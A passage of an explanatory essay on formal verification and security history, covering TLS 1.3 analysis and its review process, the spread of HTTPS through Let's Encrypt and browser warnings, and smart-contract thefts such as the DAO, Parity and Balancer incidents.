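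The modelling took about three months, and proving everything then took about a week. One automatically generated proof was almost a million lines long, and a single proof could use 100 gigabytes of memory. So much had changed since draft 10 that the team was in effect analyzing a new protocol. They broke the argument into small lemmas that Tamarin could re-prove automatically after each change, much as Intel's engineers cared about how much work re-verification took. They also annotated the standard to show how the model represented each part and what it omitted, so readers could check its coverage without knowing Tamarin. British and European research funders and the US Air Force's research office supported the work, so the companies and sites that would use TLS 1.3 did not have to pay for it directly.

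The draft fully met nearly all the modelled requirements, but the analysis found a gap in authentication. A server can ask for a client's certificate, reject it without notifying the client, and continue the connection. Cremers and colleagues give the example of a server that stores data from authenticated clients in a secure database and everything else in an insecure log. A client that treats its certificate as accepted might send sensitive data, which the server would then store in the log. The working group chose not to change this and left applications to confirm the client's status themselves.

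### A device that answers itself

In 2019, less than a year after the IETF published TLS 1.3, Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron described an attack they called Selfie. It applies when two devices, Alice's and Bob's, have the same pre-shared key, installed in advance, and each can act as either client or server. When Alice opens a connection to Bob, the attacker intercepts her messages and sends them back to her own device, which answers as a server. The handshake succeeds because both ends have the key. Alice assumes that only Bob could have answered, so she doesn't notice that she has connected to her own device.

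The attacker never learns the key and can't read the data, but the mistake can still do harm. If Alice asks Bob whether he has a copy of a file before she deletes hers, her own device answers yes, and she may delete the only copy.

The earlier proofs were correct for their models, in which one party to a pre-shared key always acts as the client and the other always as the server. The standard did not require this. If operators give each device a fixed role for each key, or have the devices check each other's identities, the attack fails. Ordinary web browsing was not at risk, since browsers identify sites by certificate and don't act as TLS servers.

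### Correct designs and faulty code

A proof about the design of TLS doesn't cover mistakes in the programs that implement it. Bhargavan and colleagues think these may be the hardest flaws to avoid. The best-known example is Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL that became public in April 2014, the same month as the first draft of TLS 1.3.

In TLS's optional "heartbeat" feature, one side sends a short text and the other returns it to show that the connection is still alive. The message includes the length of the text. OpenSSL did not check that length, so an attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent about 64,000, and receive the byte followed by whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, which could include passwords or the server's private key. The heartbeat standard requires a receiver to discard a message whose stated length is too large. OpenSSL violated this requirement for about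 two years, and no test caught it.

Researchers had already begun to connect proofs to code. The miTLS project released a TLS implementation with machine-checked security proofs in 2013, and its work led to the discovery of the Triple Handshake attack. Bhargavan and colleagues wrote RefTLS and put its protocol code in one module, which a program can translate into a ProVerif model. Both implementations could communicate with ordinary TLS software, but they served mainly as references for other developers.

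Browser makers instead adopted verified code for individual cryptographic operations. In 2017 Mozilla began to use code from HACL*, a library written in a language that lets programmers prove properties of their code and then translate it into C. The proofs show that the code is memory-safe and matches a mathematical specification. They also rule out some timing leaks by showing that secret data does not affect which instructions run or which memory addresses they use. Google's Chrome uses arithmetic code from Fiat-Crypto, which generates fast code for a chosen prime and a proof that the code is correct.

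Like Intel's divider, this arithmetic has an exact specification, and mistakes in it can occur too rarely for tests to catch. A browser maker can also replace one function with a verified version without asking any website to change. But neither library handles heartbeat messages, so neither would have prevented Heartbleed. The proofs' guarantees also depend on the correctness of the tools that check them and the compiler that translates the C code.

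### Making analysis routine

People keep proposing extensions to TLS 1.3, and any of them could undermine what the proofs established. Connolly (2024), in *Proposal*, a message to the working group's mailing list, suggested a panel of experts to look out for this. The group set up the Formal Analysis Triage Team (FATT), whose first volunteers included Cremers and Bhargavan. The TLS Working Group's *tls-fatt* page lays out the process:

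1. When the group adopts a draft, its chairs decide whether to consult the panel. They probably would for a change to how TLS derives keys or authenticates the two sides, but not for a change to a log format.
2. The panel names one member as the contact for that draft and typically has a month to reply. It can recommend no further analysis, an update to a handwritten proof, or a formal model in a particular tool.
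3. Somebody else does the analysis. This may be the draft's authors, other members of the group, or researchers whom the chairs and the panel help to find.
4. If there is an analysis, the panel reviews it during the last call, the final round of comments within the group.

FATT deliberates in private and publishes its conclusions. It cannot stop a draft, because the working group can reject its advice, and the draft moves on without it if the panel takes too long. The TLS Working Group's late 2024 slides, *TLS FATT*, list "Getting Analysis Done" among the matters still under discussion.

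In *Extensions to TLS FATT Process*, Muhammad Usama Sardar (2026), a researcher at TU Dresden, calls the process a "historic change" but thinks it unsustainable in its present form, because few people know both formal methods and TLS well and the tools are hard to learn. He complains that a draft's authors may contact the panel directly, while other group members, including those analyzing the draft, have to go through the chairs. By his account, the chairs once changed a request for "Tamarin-like" analysis to a request for Tamarin itself. He also cites a draft on password-based authentication that seemed ready for its last call before anyone had announced its contact on the panel.

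Sardar wants a public mailing list where group members can talk to the panel. He also wants authors to describe the attacker they have in mind, their security goals and the messages the two sides exchange, so that analysts don't have to guess. He accepts that authors probably have complaints of their own. The shortage of experts may be harder to fix than the rules on contact, because researchers could get prominent publications from analysing a new version of TLS and usually get less from analysing a routine extension.

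### The ML-KEM dispute

The sharpest disagreement of 2026 was over *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026), a draft that the panel never reviewed. A large quantum computer could work out the secrets in a Diffie-Hellman exchange, so an attacker can record traffic now and decrypt it once such a computer exists. ML-KEM, which the US standards agency NIST approved in 2024, is a replacement meant to resist quantum computers. The client sends a public key, and the server uses it to send back a fresh secret that only the client can recover. The draft specifies how to use ML-KEM on its own. The alternative is a hybrid that combines it with Diffie-Hellman, so that an attacker has to break both.

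Sardar asked the chairs to send the draft to FATT. He argued that moving from the hybrid to ML-KEM alone would weaken security, and that formal analysis might help resolve a dispute in which, by his count, about 25 members opposed the draft. In February 2026 Joseph Salowey, one of the chairs, explained in *Clarification on the FATT Process* why they had not sent it. He wrote that FATT exists to judge changes to the protocol, not the merits of a particular algorithm, and that the draft changed the messages and key derivation only in ways that TLS 1.3 already anticipated. He added that the hybrid version had not gone to FATT either, but conceded that the chairs should have announced their decision.

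Kobeissi did the analysis anyway in *FATT Chance* (2026), using ProVerif to study TLS 1.3 with ML-KEM alone and with the hybrid. One worry was that an attacker might exploit an asymmetry in ML-KEM, where the two sides do different jobs, whereas in Diffie-Hellman they do the same one. Kobeissi reported no attack of that kind and found support for preferring the hybrid. Sardar's next draft, *Analysis of Hybrid Key Exchange* (2026), accepted that the asymmetry "is not a problem".

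The first last call, in November 2025, ended without consensus, as the chairs reported in *WG Last Call* (2025). After a third last call, Salowey declared rough consensus on 19 July 2026. Sardar had dropped his opposition by then, but Kobeissi and the cryptographers Tanja Lange and Daniel J. Bernstein still objected. In *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (2026), the security consultant Ivezic reports that the chairs put support at "roughly 7/10" among established participants and people with demonstrated expertise. Ivezic thinks the decision is defensible but faults the chairs for declining to explain the figure further.

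By October the draft was waiting for publication. It will be marked "N" in the column for recommended methods, which means the IETF has made no statement about its suitability, while the main hybrid has a "Y". Connolly cites Kobeissi's analysis in the draft's security section, although Kobeissi opposed publication. Kobeissi had analyzed whether ML-KEM fits safely into TLS, but the remaining objectors mainly doubted that anyone should rely on ML-KEM alone. A symbolic tool such as ProVerif has to assume the strength of an algorithm, so such an analysis could not have settled their main objection.

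## HTTPS: how encryption became the default on the web

TLS protects people only on sites that use it, however thoroughly researchers analyze it. HTTPS, which sends web pages over TLS, dates from the mid-1990s, yet in 2015, 55 to 70 percent of page loads in Google's Chrome browser were still unencrypted (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, *Let's Encrypt*, 2019). By about 2020, that had fallen to between 1 and 5 percent (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, *HTTPS by default*, 2025). In between, certificates became free and automatic, and browsers gave site owners more and more reasons to use them.

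### Why site owners waited

Certificate authorities issue the certificates that HTTPS needs. In 2015 the five largest paid authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a single domain. One authority, StartCom, had given free certificates to non-commercial sites since 2011, but it charged to cancel them. That became a problem when the Heartbleed bug forced many sites to replace their certificates.

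The work also put people off. An administrator had to generate a key, file a request, prove control of the domain, sometimes wait days, and then edit the server's settings by hand. Aas and colleagues cite usability studies in which installation alone often took over an hour. Administrators had to repeat the process every year or so, and owners let about 20 percent of certificates expire before renewing them. A 2013 study found that only 45 percent of certificates were correctly configured. Mayer, Krombholz and colleagues describe secure deployment as a challenge even for experienced administrators in *Securing the Internet, One HTTP 200 OK at a Time*.

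Owners also feared that encryption would slow their sites down. By 2019 the overhead was negligible for typical sites, but the fear persisted. The technology news site CNET had worried about speed, search ranking and advertising income before it switched to HTTPS. According to Justia's live blog of a 2017 Google developer event, all three improved after the switch. This is a single case, presented at an event run by Google, which wanted other sites to switch.

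Content from other companies was a harder obstacle. A browser will not let an HTTPS page load scripts over plain HTTP, so a site that switches before its suppliers support HTTPS can break. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) counted 262 requests to 41 sources on the Washington Post's home page. Such a publisher had to wait for its advertising and analytics suppliers to support HTTPS, or replace them. Visitors would notice little benefit from this work, because browsers showed ordinary HTTP pages without any warning.

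### From Firesheep to "Not Secure"

In October 2010 a software developer, Eric Butler, released Firesheep, an add-on for the Firefox browser. At the time, many sites encrypted only the login page. After login, the browser identified the user by sending a cookie, a small piece of stored data, with every unencrypted request, and anyone on the same open Wi-Fi network could copy it. Firesheep listed the people nearby and let its user take over an account by double-clicking a name. Facebook offered HTTPS as an option three months later, and Twitter made it the default in February 2012. Gmail had already made it the default in January 2010.

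In June 2013, the press began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former US National Security Agency contractor, that showed the agency and its partners collecting internet traffic on a huge scale. Yahoo made HTTPS the default for its email in January 2014. Other reports showed internet providers inserting advertisements and tracking codes into customers' unencrypted traffic.

Pressure from large institutions followed:

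- In August 2014 Google began to favour HTTPS sites in its search results, though only as "a very lightweight signal".
- In 2015 the White House told federal agencies to use HTTPS. 18F (2017), a US government technology office, found that federal sites had since overtaken the private sector.
- In December 2015 Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority, opened to the public.
- In April 2016 Chrome stopped giving a user's location to sites on plain HTTP.
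- In January 2017 Chrome and Firefox began to warn about HTTP pages that asked for passwords.
- In July 2018 Chrome marked every HTTP page "Not secure".

The encrypted share of desktop browsing rose by more than ten percentage points in 2016. EFF (2017), the digital rights group that helped start Let's Encrypt, put the share at about half in February 2017 and 66 percent by the end of that year. ISRG (2019), the nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt, put it at over 80 percent worldwide in 2019.

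These figures depend heavily on what one counts. Felt and colleagues imagine two people who read the same nine unencrypted search results. Alice opens each in a new tab, so she loads Google's encrypted page once and 10 percent of her page loads are encrypted. Bob presses "Back" after each result, which reloads Google, so his share is 50 percent. In the United States in February 2017, the encrypted share for Chrome on Windows was 63 percent by one count and 77 percent by another.

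### How ACME issues a certificate

Let's Encrypt issues every certificate by software. A program on the site's server communicates with it through ACME, a protocol that the IETF has since made a standard. *Let's Encrypt* describes the usual sequence:

1. The program creates a pair of keys and registers the public one as its account. It signs later requests with the private one.
2. It orders a certificate for a domain, say example.com.
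3. Let's Encrypt replies with a random token and a list of ways to prove control of the domain.
4. The program puts a file containing the token at a set address on example.com and reports that it is ready.
5. Let's Encrypt fetches the file and checks the token.
6. The program sends the public key that the site will use for HTTPS. Let's Encrypt signs a certificate for that key and returns it.
7. The program installs the certificate, and repeats the process before it expires.

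The weak point is step 5. The site may not have a certificate yet, so Let's Encrypt has to fetch the file over an unencrypted connection. An attacker who can reroute that request to another server can pass the check and get a genuine certificate for somebody else's site. Let's Encrypt therefore makes the request from its main data centre and several remote locations at once. The main data centre and enough of the remote locations must receive the correct file. Newsroom America's *Let's Encrypt to Cut Certificate Lifetimes to 64 Days From February 2027* (2026) reports a plan to increase the number of remote locations from four to six in November 2026.

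ACME was also formally analysed before it became a standard. In 2017 Bhargavan, Kobeissi and a colleague modelled it and found subtle weaknesses in authentication, which the second version fixed. The next serious flaw arose because one method of proving control of a domain assumed that hosting companies stopped customers from uploading certificates for domains they did not own. In early 2018 Franz Rosén showed that many companies allowed this, and Let's Encrypt immediately disabled the method.

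Aas and colleagues argue that Let's Encrypt could offer free certificates only because it was automated. It ran on about $3 million in 2018, with software doing nearly all the daily work. Free certificates in turn made automation worthwhile for hosting companies, which could hardly have bought one for each of millions of small customers. By 2019, around 200 of these companies had built Let's Encrypt into their services, and many of their customers got HTTPS without doing anything.

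Let's Encrypt's certificates worked in nearly every browser from the start, because IdenTrust, an established certificate authority, vouched for them. A site therefore got the full benefit of HTTPS on the day it switched, without waiting for others to adopt anything. DANE, a rival scheme built on DNSSEC, needed browsers to change first. The IETF published it three years before Let's Encrypt opened, but by 2019 it was essentially unused on the web.

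### Which cause did the work?

Page-load data start too late to show the effect of the early events. The Chrome series that Felt and colleagues use starts in July 2014 and the Firefox series a year later, so neither shows a trend before Firesheep or Snowden, and Chrome's covers only a month before the ranking signal. Scans in 2012 and 2013 had already found a 23 percent rise in the number of top-million sites with certificates. Snowden's disclosures did not inspire Let's Encrypt, because two teams had been working on the idea since 2012 and joined forces in May 2013, a month before the first disclosures. Felt and colleagues attribute some of the change at large sites to "growing public demand," which Snowden may well have increased, but they don't measure that demand.

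Let's Encrypt's direct effect on page loads was small. In January 2019 it had issued 57 percent of all valid certificates, but that September its certificates accounted for only 3.7 percent of the full TLS handshakes in a test version of Firefox. People spend most of their time on a few large sites, which could always afford certificates. Thompson, Savage and colleagues (2018) likewise credit a minority of popular sites for the fact that most page views were encrypted.

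A better test is how quickly unencrypted sites disappeared. Aas and colleagues followed about 141,000 sites that stayed among the top million throughout. The percentages here come from their counts:

| Snapshot | Sites without TLS | Fall since previous snapshot | Sites using Let's Encrypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2015 | 62,142 | | None |
| January 2016 | 56,280 | 9% in 4 to 6 months | 330 |
| February 2017 | 48,511 | 14% in 13 months | 8,199 |
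| January 2018 | 30,115 | 38% in 11 months | 18,326 |
| January 2019 | 20,362 | 32% in 12 months | 30,229 |

The number was already falling before Let's Encrypt opened, and fell more slowly in its first full year. The decline sped up sharply in 2017, just after browsers began warning about unencrypted password pages. Let's Encrypt also added these sites faster that year, but the rate rose only from about 600 a month to about 920. Three-quarters of the long-established popular sites with its certificates had previously used another certificate authority, so many of its users weren't new to encryption.

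The timing therefore suggests that the warnings led site owners to switch. But hosting companies were moving customers to HTTPS in the same period, and Google had announced the password warning in September 2016, so some owners will have acted before it appeared. Yearly snapshots are also too far apart to isolate the effect of the July 2018 label. A bigger difficulty is that the effects of the warnings and free certificates probably depended on each other, since the warnings gave owners a reason to switch and free certificates made switching easy. Nobody knows how many of those owners would have paid $178 a year for a certificate to remove the warning.

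HTTPS use varied even between countries with the same browsers and free certificates. In February 2017, Chrome users on Windows loaded 36 percent of pages over HTTPS in Japan, compared with 63 percent in the United States. Felt and colleagues could not explain the gap.

### A few browsers that can refuse

Browser makers can enforce HTTPS because almost every visitor reaches a site through one of a handful of browsers. They have mostly used that power late, because people would learn to ignore a warning that appeared on half of all pages. Each stronger measure had to wait until plain HTTP was rarer.

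Most recently, in October 2026, Chrome became the first browser to ask all users by default for permission before opening a public site over plain HTTP. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, explain that the old label appeared only after the data was exposed, and that many users missed it. The label also never appeared when an HTTP address immediately redirected to an encrypted one, although an attacker could hijack that first connection. Pogorelec (2026), in *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*, reports that nearly 95 percent of desktop users see no such prompt in a given week.

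Most of the remaining unencrypted page loads are on private networks. Millions of home routers share the address 192.168.0.1, so no authority can certify who owns it. Chrome exempts such addresses. Thompson and colleagues report that, without them, 98 percent of page loads are encrypted on Windows and over 99 percent on Android and Mac. Firefox's figures are lower. ISRG (2025) reports a worldwide share of around 80 percent, which has been flat for years, and a share close to 95 percent in the United States. ISRG suspects that internal company sites account for some of the unencrypted page loads, but says it knows little about the rest.

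Browser makers also control which certificate authorities are accepted, since each browser or operating system has a list of those it trusts. According to Increment, they sometimes remove an authority for breaking the rules. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (3 December 2026) gave authorities and sites until 15 March 2027 to stop relying on authorities' keys of one common type, P-256. After that, Chrome will show a full-page warning on any site whose certificate depends on such a key.

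### Too much power, and too much work for small sites

The speed of that deadline illustrates one objection, that a few organisations now decide what everybody else must do. Google makes Chrome and also runs the search engine that rewarded HTTPS. Let's Encrypt grew from serving 492 million websites to 762 million in a year, according to ISRG's 2025 annual report. Let's Encrypt must obey US sanctions, and in 2019 nearly all sites with certificates under Iran's .ir domain depended on it.

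Shorter certificate lifetimes make that dependence riskier. *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* (2025) explains that Let's Encrypt will cut its standard lifetime from 90 days to 45 by 2028, under industry rules that bind every public certificate authority, to limit how long a stolen key stays useful. But this also leaves sites less time to recover from an outage. A site that renews two-thirds of the way through a certificate's lifetime has 30 days left before a 90-day certificate expires, 15 with a 45-day certificate, and two with the optional six-day certificates. The outage tracker Pingoru's page *Let's Encrypt* (2026) lists a fault on 20 October 2026 that made valid checks fail.

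A site can switch from Let's Encrypt to another authority by changing a few settings, because ACME is an open standard and other authorities, including Google's, also issue free certificates through it. Aas and colleagues attribute much of the concentration to web hosting, since half the names on Let's Encrypt's certificates were on ten networks. Both points are fair, but neither shows that the other authorities could take on hundreds of millions of sites at short notice.

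Some owners of small sites objected to the campaign. Dave Winer, a pioneer of blogging, argued that much of the web is an archive that nobody maintains, and that Google had no right to mark it as unsafe. A page of old essays collects no passwords and contains no secrets, but supporters of HTTPS reply that the attacker's target is the reader. In 2015, China's "Great Cannon" inserted code into ordinary unencrypted pages to make visitors' browsers attack other websites, and it could have used a page of essays in the same way.

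That is a good reason to encrypt even harmless pages, and most owners can now do so with almost no effort or money. It is still harder for owners whose host doesn't offer automatic certificates, and an abandoned site has nobody to set up encryption. Chrome's prompt lets readers continue to an unencrypted site, but some will probably turn back.

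## Smart contracts: theft, code that cannot be changed, and verification

Smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain, a record that many independent computers keep in common. Their developers often can't change them, whereas a website's owner can replace a faulty page or certificate in minutes. Ethereum, the best-known platform for smart contracts, opened in 2015. Within a year, a thief had used a flaw in its largest contract to take about $53 million. Three months later, formal verification was a main topic at Ethereum's developer conference.

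### Code at a fixed address

Developers usually write Ethereum contracts in Solidity. A compiler turns the source code into bytecode, the low-level instructions that the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM) runs. The developer then places it at a fixed address. Every computer in the network runs the same bytecode on the same transactions and gets the same result, as Peng, Wu and Zhou explain in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026).

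Nobody can edit the bytecode at a smart contract's address, which is part of the appeal because users don't have to trust the developer to leave the rules alone. Developers can still change the rules if they give users a small contract that forwards calls to a second one, which they can replace. But anyone who steals the key used to replace it can install code that pays everything to themselves. Some developers include a pause switch instead. With either design, a thief's transfer is normally final, whereas a bank can sometimes reverse a fraudulent payment.

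### Paying before recording

The DAO was an investment fund without managers. Members bought in with ether, Ethereum's currency, and voted on which projects to support. A smart contract held the money. The fund raised more than $150 million in May 2016, as Fortune (2016) reported.

The thief used a flaw called re-entrancy. Take a simpler contract that holds 100 ether for its users, 10 of which belong to an attacker. Its withdrawal function has three steps:

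1. Look up the caller's recorded balance.
2. Send the caller that much ether.
3. Set the recorded balance to 0.

When a contract sends ether to another contract, it also runs code in the receiving contract, according to DAO Wiki's *Potential attacks*. The attacker therefore withdraws through a contract whose code calls the withdrawal function again. This second call runs between steps 2 and 3 of the first, when the balance is still 10, so the function sends another 10.

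| | Ether in the contract | Attacker's recorded balance | Sum of all recorded balances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| After the first payment | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| After the second payment | 80 | 10 | 100 |
| After the tenth payment | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| After step 3 finally runs | 0 | 0 | 90 |

The contract now owes its other users 90 ether and has none. It should maintain the invariant that the ether it holds never falls below the sum of the recorded balances. An honest withdrawal also breaks this invariant between steps 2 and 3, but does no harm because nobody else's code runs then. The lock that two processes can both take has the same weakness, a gap between reading a value and changing it. Swapping steps 2 and 3 repairs the contract, because the recorded balance is then 0 before any ether leaves.

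The flaw was publicly known before the theft. CoinDesk's *Leaderless DAO Put to the Test Following Ethereum Vulnerability* (2016), published three days earlier, describes it as a general problem with how some developers wrote Solidity. According to WithSecure Labs (2016), the DAO's developers knew of it by 12 June, and one of the fund's creators wrote that the DAO was not at risk. On 17 June the thief took 3.6 million ether, about a third of the fund, in a few hours.

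Somebody claiming to be the attacker then published an open letter describing the flaw as a feature that rewarded members with additional ether, which the writer had "rightfully claimed". This argument is hard to answer if the code is the whole agreement, because then whatever the code allows is correct. The DAO had no separate specification that a computer could check.

The DAO's own rules locked the stolen ether for about 27 days. In *CRITICAL UPDATE Re*, Ethereum's creator, Buterin (2016), proposed a software change that would make the network reject any transaction moving it. Hacking Distributed's *Posts from June 2016* (2016) reported that attackers could use this change to disrupt the network. In July, most of the network adopted a more drastic change, which moved the ether to a contract from which investors could withdraw it. People who objected kept running the old version, now called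 Ethereum Classic.

bad.technology's *The DAO Hack* puts the fund at 14 percent of all ether in existence, which probably helps explain why so many people accepted an exception. Victims of later failures could not count on one.

### Two failures at Parity

Parity, an Ethereum software company, offered a wallet contract that several owners could control together. To save on fees, Parity made each customer's wallet a small contract that borrowed its functions from one shared library contract. Anyone could call the function that sets a wallet's owners, even on a wallet already in use. In July 2017 an attacker used it to become the owner of three wallets and took about $30 million in ether.

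Parity published a new library in which that function worked only on a wallet without owners. But the library was a contract of the same kind, and it had no owners. In November 2017 a user took ownership of the library and called the function that deletes a contract. Several hundred wallets holding about $150 million in ether lost the code they needed to pay out. Some developers proposed another change to Ethereum to restore the library, but the community did not adopt it.

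The rule "Once a wallet has owners, only they can change who the owners are" is easy to write down, and checking the July code against it would have found the flaw. The November library satisfied that rule, so to find its flaw the developers would also have needed to state that the library must always have an owner, or that nobody can delete it while wallets depend on it.

### From Devcon2 to a model of the machine

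On the day of the DAO theft, Buterin advised developers not to put more than about $10 million into most contracts until they had more experience or better tools. He also listed formal verification among the tools that Ethereum's grant programmes would fund. By September, several talks at Devcon2, Ethereum's developer conference, had covered formal verification, and *In Formal Verification Push, Ethereum Seeks Smart Contract Certainty* (Rizzo, 2016) called it "a new blockchain buzzword".

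Smart contracts suited proof for some of the same reasons Intel's arithmetic did. They were short, and mistakes in them were expensive and hard to fix. The EVM also had a written specification of only 32 pages. Yoichi Hirai, a verification engineer at the Ethereum Foundation, told the conference that when he saw it, he thought he could translate it and prove things about contracts.

Work on verifying smart contracts began before the DAO theft, which made it more urgent. Solidity's developers had prototypes for a verification tool in October 2015, before the DAO existed. The speakers were also cautious about what verification could do. Grant Passmore, whose company launched a verification product at the event, said it was hard to know whether it would have caught the DAO's flaw. Developers could check for problems of that kind afterwards, he said, "but you have to know what to look for".

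Hirai's idea needed a model of the EVM exact enough for proofs. In *A Language-Independent Approach to Smart Contract Verification*, Chen, Park and Roşu describe KEVM, which defines each EVM instruction as a rule for changing the machine's state. The K framework generates an interpreter and a verifier from these rules, so researchers could run the model like an ordinary EVM, and they tested it against Ethereum's official suite of 40,683 tests. It ran about ten times slower than the official software, but faster than they had expected.

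Somebody still has to specify a contract before it can be verified. One of the first targets was ERC20, the common token standard, which had only an informal English description. If Alice has 100 tokens and Bob has 50, and she sends him 30, the formal version requires the balances to become 70 and 80. It also requires that the amount isn't negative, that Alice has enough, and that Bob's new balance isn't too large for the contract to store.

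Alice sending 30 tokens to herself is a separate case. A carelessly written program might read her balance twice, as sender and as recipient, and get 100 both times. It would then write 70 and overwrite it with 130, giving her 30 extra tokens.

One developer took about two weeks to write and document the token specification, and engineers then had to restate it in terms of EVM bytecode. Chen and colleagues list six contracts that their tools had verified since December 2017. In February 2018 the Ethereum Foundation gave its first security grant to Runtime Verification, a company that works with K, to verify a contract called Casper. MacKay (2018) reports that the company's engineers found several bugs in the contract and others in the compiler for Vyper, the language the contract was written in.

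### The deposit contract

The same company then took on the deposit contract, which all of Ethereum would depend on. Ethereum was preparing to replace mining with a system in which participants lock up ether and can lose some of it if they cheat. They would all send their ether to this one contract.

The contract has to publish one short fingerprint, or hash, of the whole list of deposits, so that other software can check whether a deposit is on the list. To compute it, the contract uses a Merkle tree. It hashes the deposits in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash, the root, is left. In a tree with room for four deposits, the root is H(H(d1, d2), H(d3, d4)), where H is the hash function and d1 to d4 are the deposits.

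Rehashing the whole list after every deposit would cost too much. When d3 arrives, the contract uses the stored value of H(d1, d2) instead of d1 and d2, and a fixed filler for the missing d4. The real tree has 32 levels and room for about 4.3 billion deposits, but the contract only has to store one hash per level. This saves a lot of money, but it is hard to see from the code that it always gives the right root.

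The team first proved that it does, for a simplified version of the program, as Runtime Verification's *Formal Verification of Ethereum 2.0 Deposit Contract (Part I)* reports. This work exposed a design error that made the contract report the root of an empty tree once the last place in the tree was full. In the small example, adding d4 would have made all four deposits seem to disappear. Nobody could have triggered the error on the real contract, because each deposit had to be at least 1 ether and far fewer than 4.3 billion ether exist. The developers still fixed it, by leaving the last place unused.

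The second stage, in January 2020, covered the compiled bytecode. Runtime Verification's *End-to-End Formal Verification of Ethereum 2.0 Deposit Smart Contract* limits its scope to correct behaviour within a single transaction, excluding anything that happens across transactions or outside the blockchain. Because the team checked the bytecode itself, the proof didn't depend on the Vyper compiler, in which they found several new critical bugs. The research paper of the same title also reports a bug in how the contract handled invalid inputs. The team also had to consider future changes to Ethereum, since the bytecode would stay the same while the machine running it changed.

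Ethereum's developers later replaced the Vyper contract with one written in Solidity. According to the project notes in *Deposit Contract*, the new version had its own verification by June 2020. It went live that November. Consensys, an Ethereum software company that later verified the contract separately, counted about 7.16 million ether in deposits, then worth $25 billion.

This contract is unusually well suited to formal verification because it does a single job, it never changes, and the foundation that paid for the work had a strong interest in the result.

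### Provers for sale and a language built for proof

Companies such as Certora sell verification to projects without their own specialists. A developer or a Certora engineer writes a rule, such as "nobody can withdraw more than they deposited". Certora's prover combines the rule with the contract's bytecode into one logical formula and searches for values that break the rule. It returns a counterexample, a proof, or no answer if the formula is too hard to solve. In June 2025 Certora reported that its engineers had used this method to find and fix an error in how a project called infiniFi redeemed its users' funds.

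Facebook took another approach in 2019 with Move, a language for its planned currency, Libra. In Move, a coin is a value that a program can move but can't copy or accidentally discard, and the system rejects any code that would do either. In the original language, a contract also couldn't call unknown code in the middle of a payment, which ruled out the kind of re-entrancy used against the DAO. Developers can write further properties next to each function, and the Move Prover checks them automatically. Facebook's currency never launched, but the Aptos and Sui blockchains use versions of the language.

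A contract can follow these rules about coins and still get its arithmetic wrong. In May 2025 a thief took about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on Sui, by exploiting a faulty check for numbers that were too large.

Compilers also remain a weak point. CertiK's *DeepSEA* recounts that thieves stole from the exchange Curve in 2023 because a bug in the Vyper compiler had broken its protection against re-entrancy. A proof about the source code would have missed the bug. *Deep Verification*, part of Vyper's own documentation, states that no widely used contract language yet has a complete chain of proof from source to bytecode.

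### Has theft fallen?

Reliable figures on how many projects use proof are hard to find. Certora's client list includes several large lending and staking projects, but it doesn't show what share of the market they make up. Peng and colleagues describe the usual practice in 2026 as manual audits by security firms and contests in which independent auditors look for flaws. Proof doesn't appear in that description, so it is probably still a minority practice.

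Total losses have not fallen. *Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026* (Francis, 2026) puts them at $8.74 billion by early November 2026, compared with $2.51 billion in 2025. But $6.3 billion of the 2026 total came from one theft in October, when hackers attacked the system that signs transactions at the exchange Binance and took the money in about 20 minutes, according to *Gone in 20 minutes, how the biggest heist in crypto history unfolded* (The Straits Times, 2026). Without that theft, the 2026 total would be about $2.44 billion, close to the previous year's.

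These totals are a poor test of verification because so much of the money is lost through stolen keys and deceived staff, which no proof about a contract can prevent. *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (Rivas, 2026) cites the security firm CertiK's figure of $268.2 million for all November losses, so wallet breaches made up 77 percent. A fair test would compare verified contracts with similar unverified ones and account for verified projects having more money and more careful developers.

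### What the proofs about Balancer covered

The Balancer theft of 3 November 2025 is a more direct test, because Balancer had paid for formal verification. Balancer is an exchange made of contracts called pools. Each pool holds two or more tokens, sets a price by formula, and issues shares to the people who supplied them.

Some pools hold tokens with different values, so the contract multiplies amounts by an exchange rate and discards any fraction of a unit before it calculates a price. A unit is a billionth of a billionth of a token. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the security firm OpenZeppelin, give an example from the attack. The attacker asked for 17 units of a token at a rate of about 1.058. The contract cut the result from 17.99 to 17, so it charged for about 5.5 percent less than the attacker received. In an ordinary trade, the contract loses less than one unit out of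 billions of billions, which is too little to notice.

The attacker made the loss matter by shrinking the pool:

1. Balancer let users make a batch of swaps and settle up at the end. The attacker used this to borrow shares in the pool and trade them for nearly all its tokens.
2. With as few as 18 units of a token left, the attacker made many tiny swaps and underpaid each time. This lowered the value that the contract calculated for the whole pool, and so the price of its shares.
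3. The attacker bought back the borrowed shares at the lower price and kept the difference.

BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts the losses at over $125 million, including losses at other exchanges that had copied the code. About $45 million was reportedly recovered.

Three of the firms that had examined Balancer's code have published accounts of what they did. Besides Brener and colleagues' account, these are Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) and Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025). Each firm has a reputation to protect, but their accounts agree on the main points. Developers introduced the flaw between July and September 2021, when they added exchange rates to pools whose rounding had been safe without them.

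| Date | Reviewer | What it examined | Where the flaw was |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to March 2021 | OpenZeppelin | The first pools and the vault that holds their tokens | Not yet in the code |
| April 2021 | Trail of Bits | An early version | Not yet in the code, though similar rounding errors were |
| August to September 2021 | OpenZeppelin | Changes to one type of pool | In newer pools outside the audit |
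| October 2021 | Trail of Bits | Linear pools | Reported, with "undetermined severity" |
| 2022 | Certora | Stable pools, by proof and by hand | Outside the properties it proved |
| September 2022 | Trail of Bits | Composable stable pools, the type later robbed | In an arithmetic library outside the audit |

According to a warning in a code comment, the rounding would have minimal effect, and would cause no error at all unless another developer replaced the function that supplies the scaling factor, as happened in the later pools.

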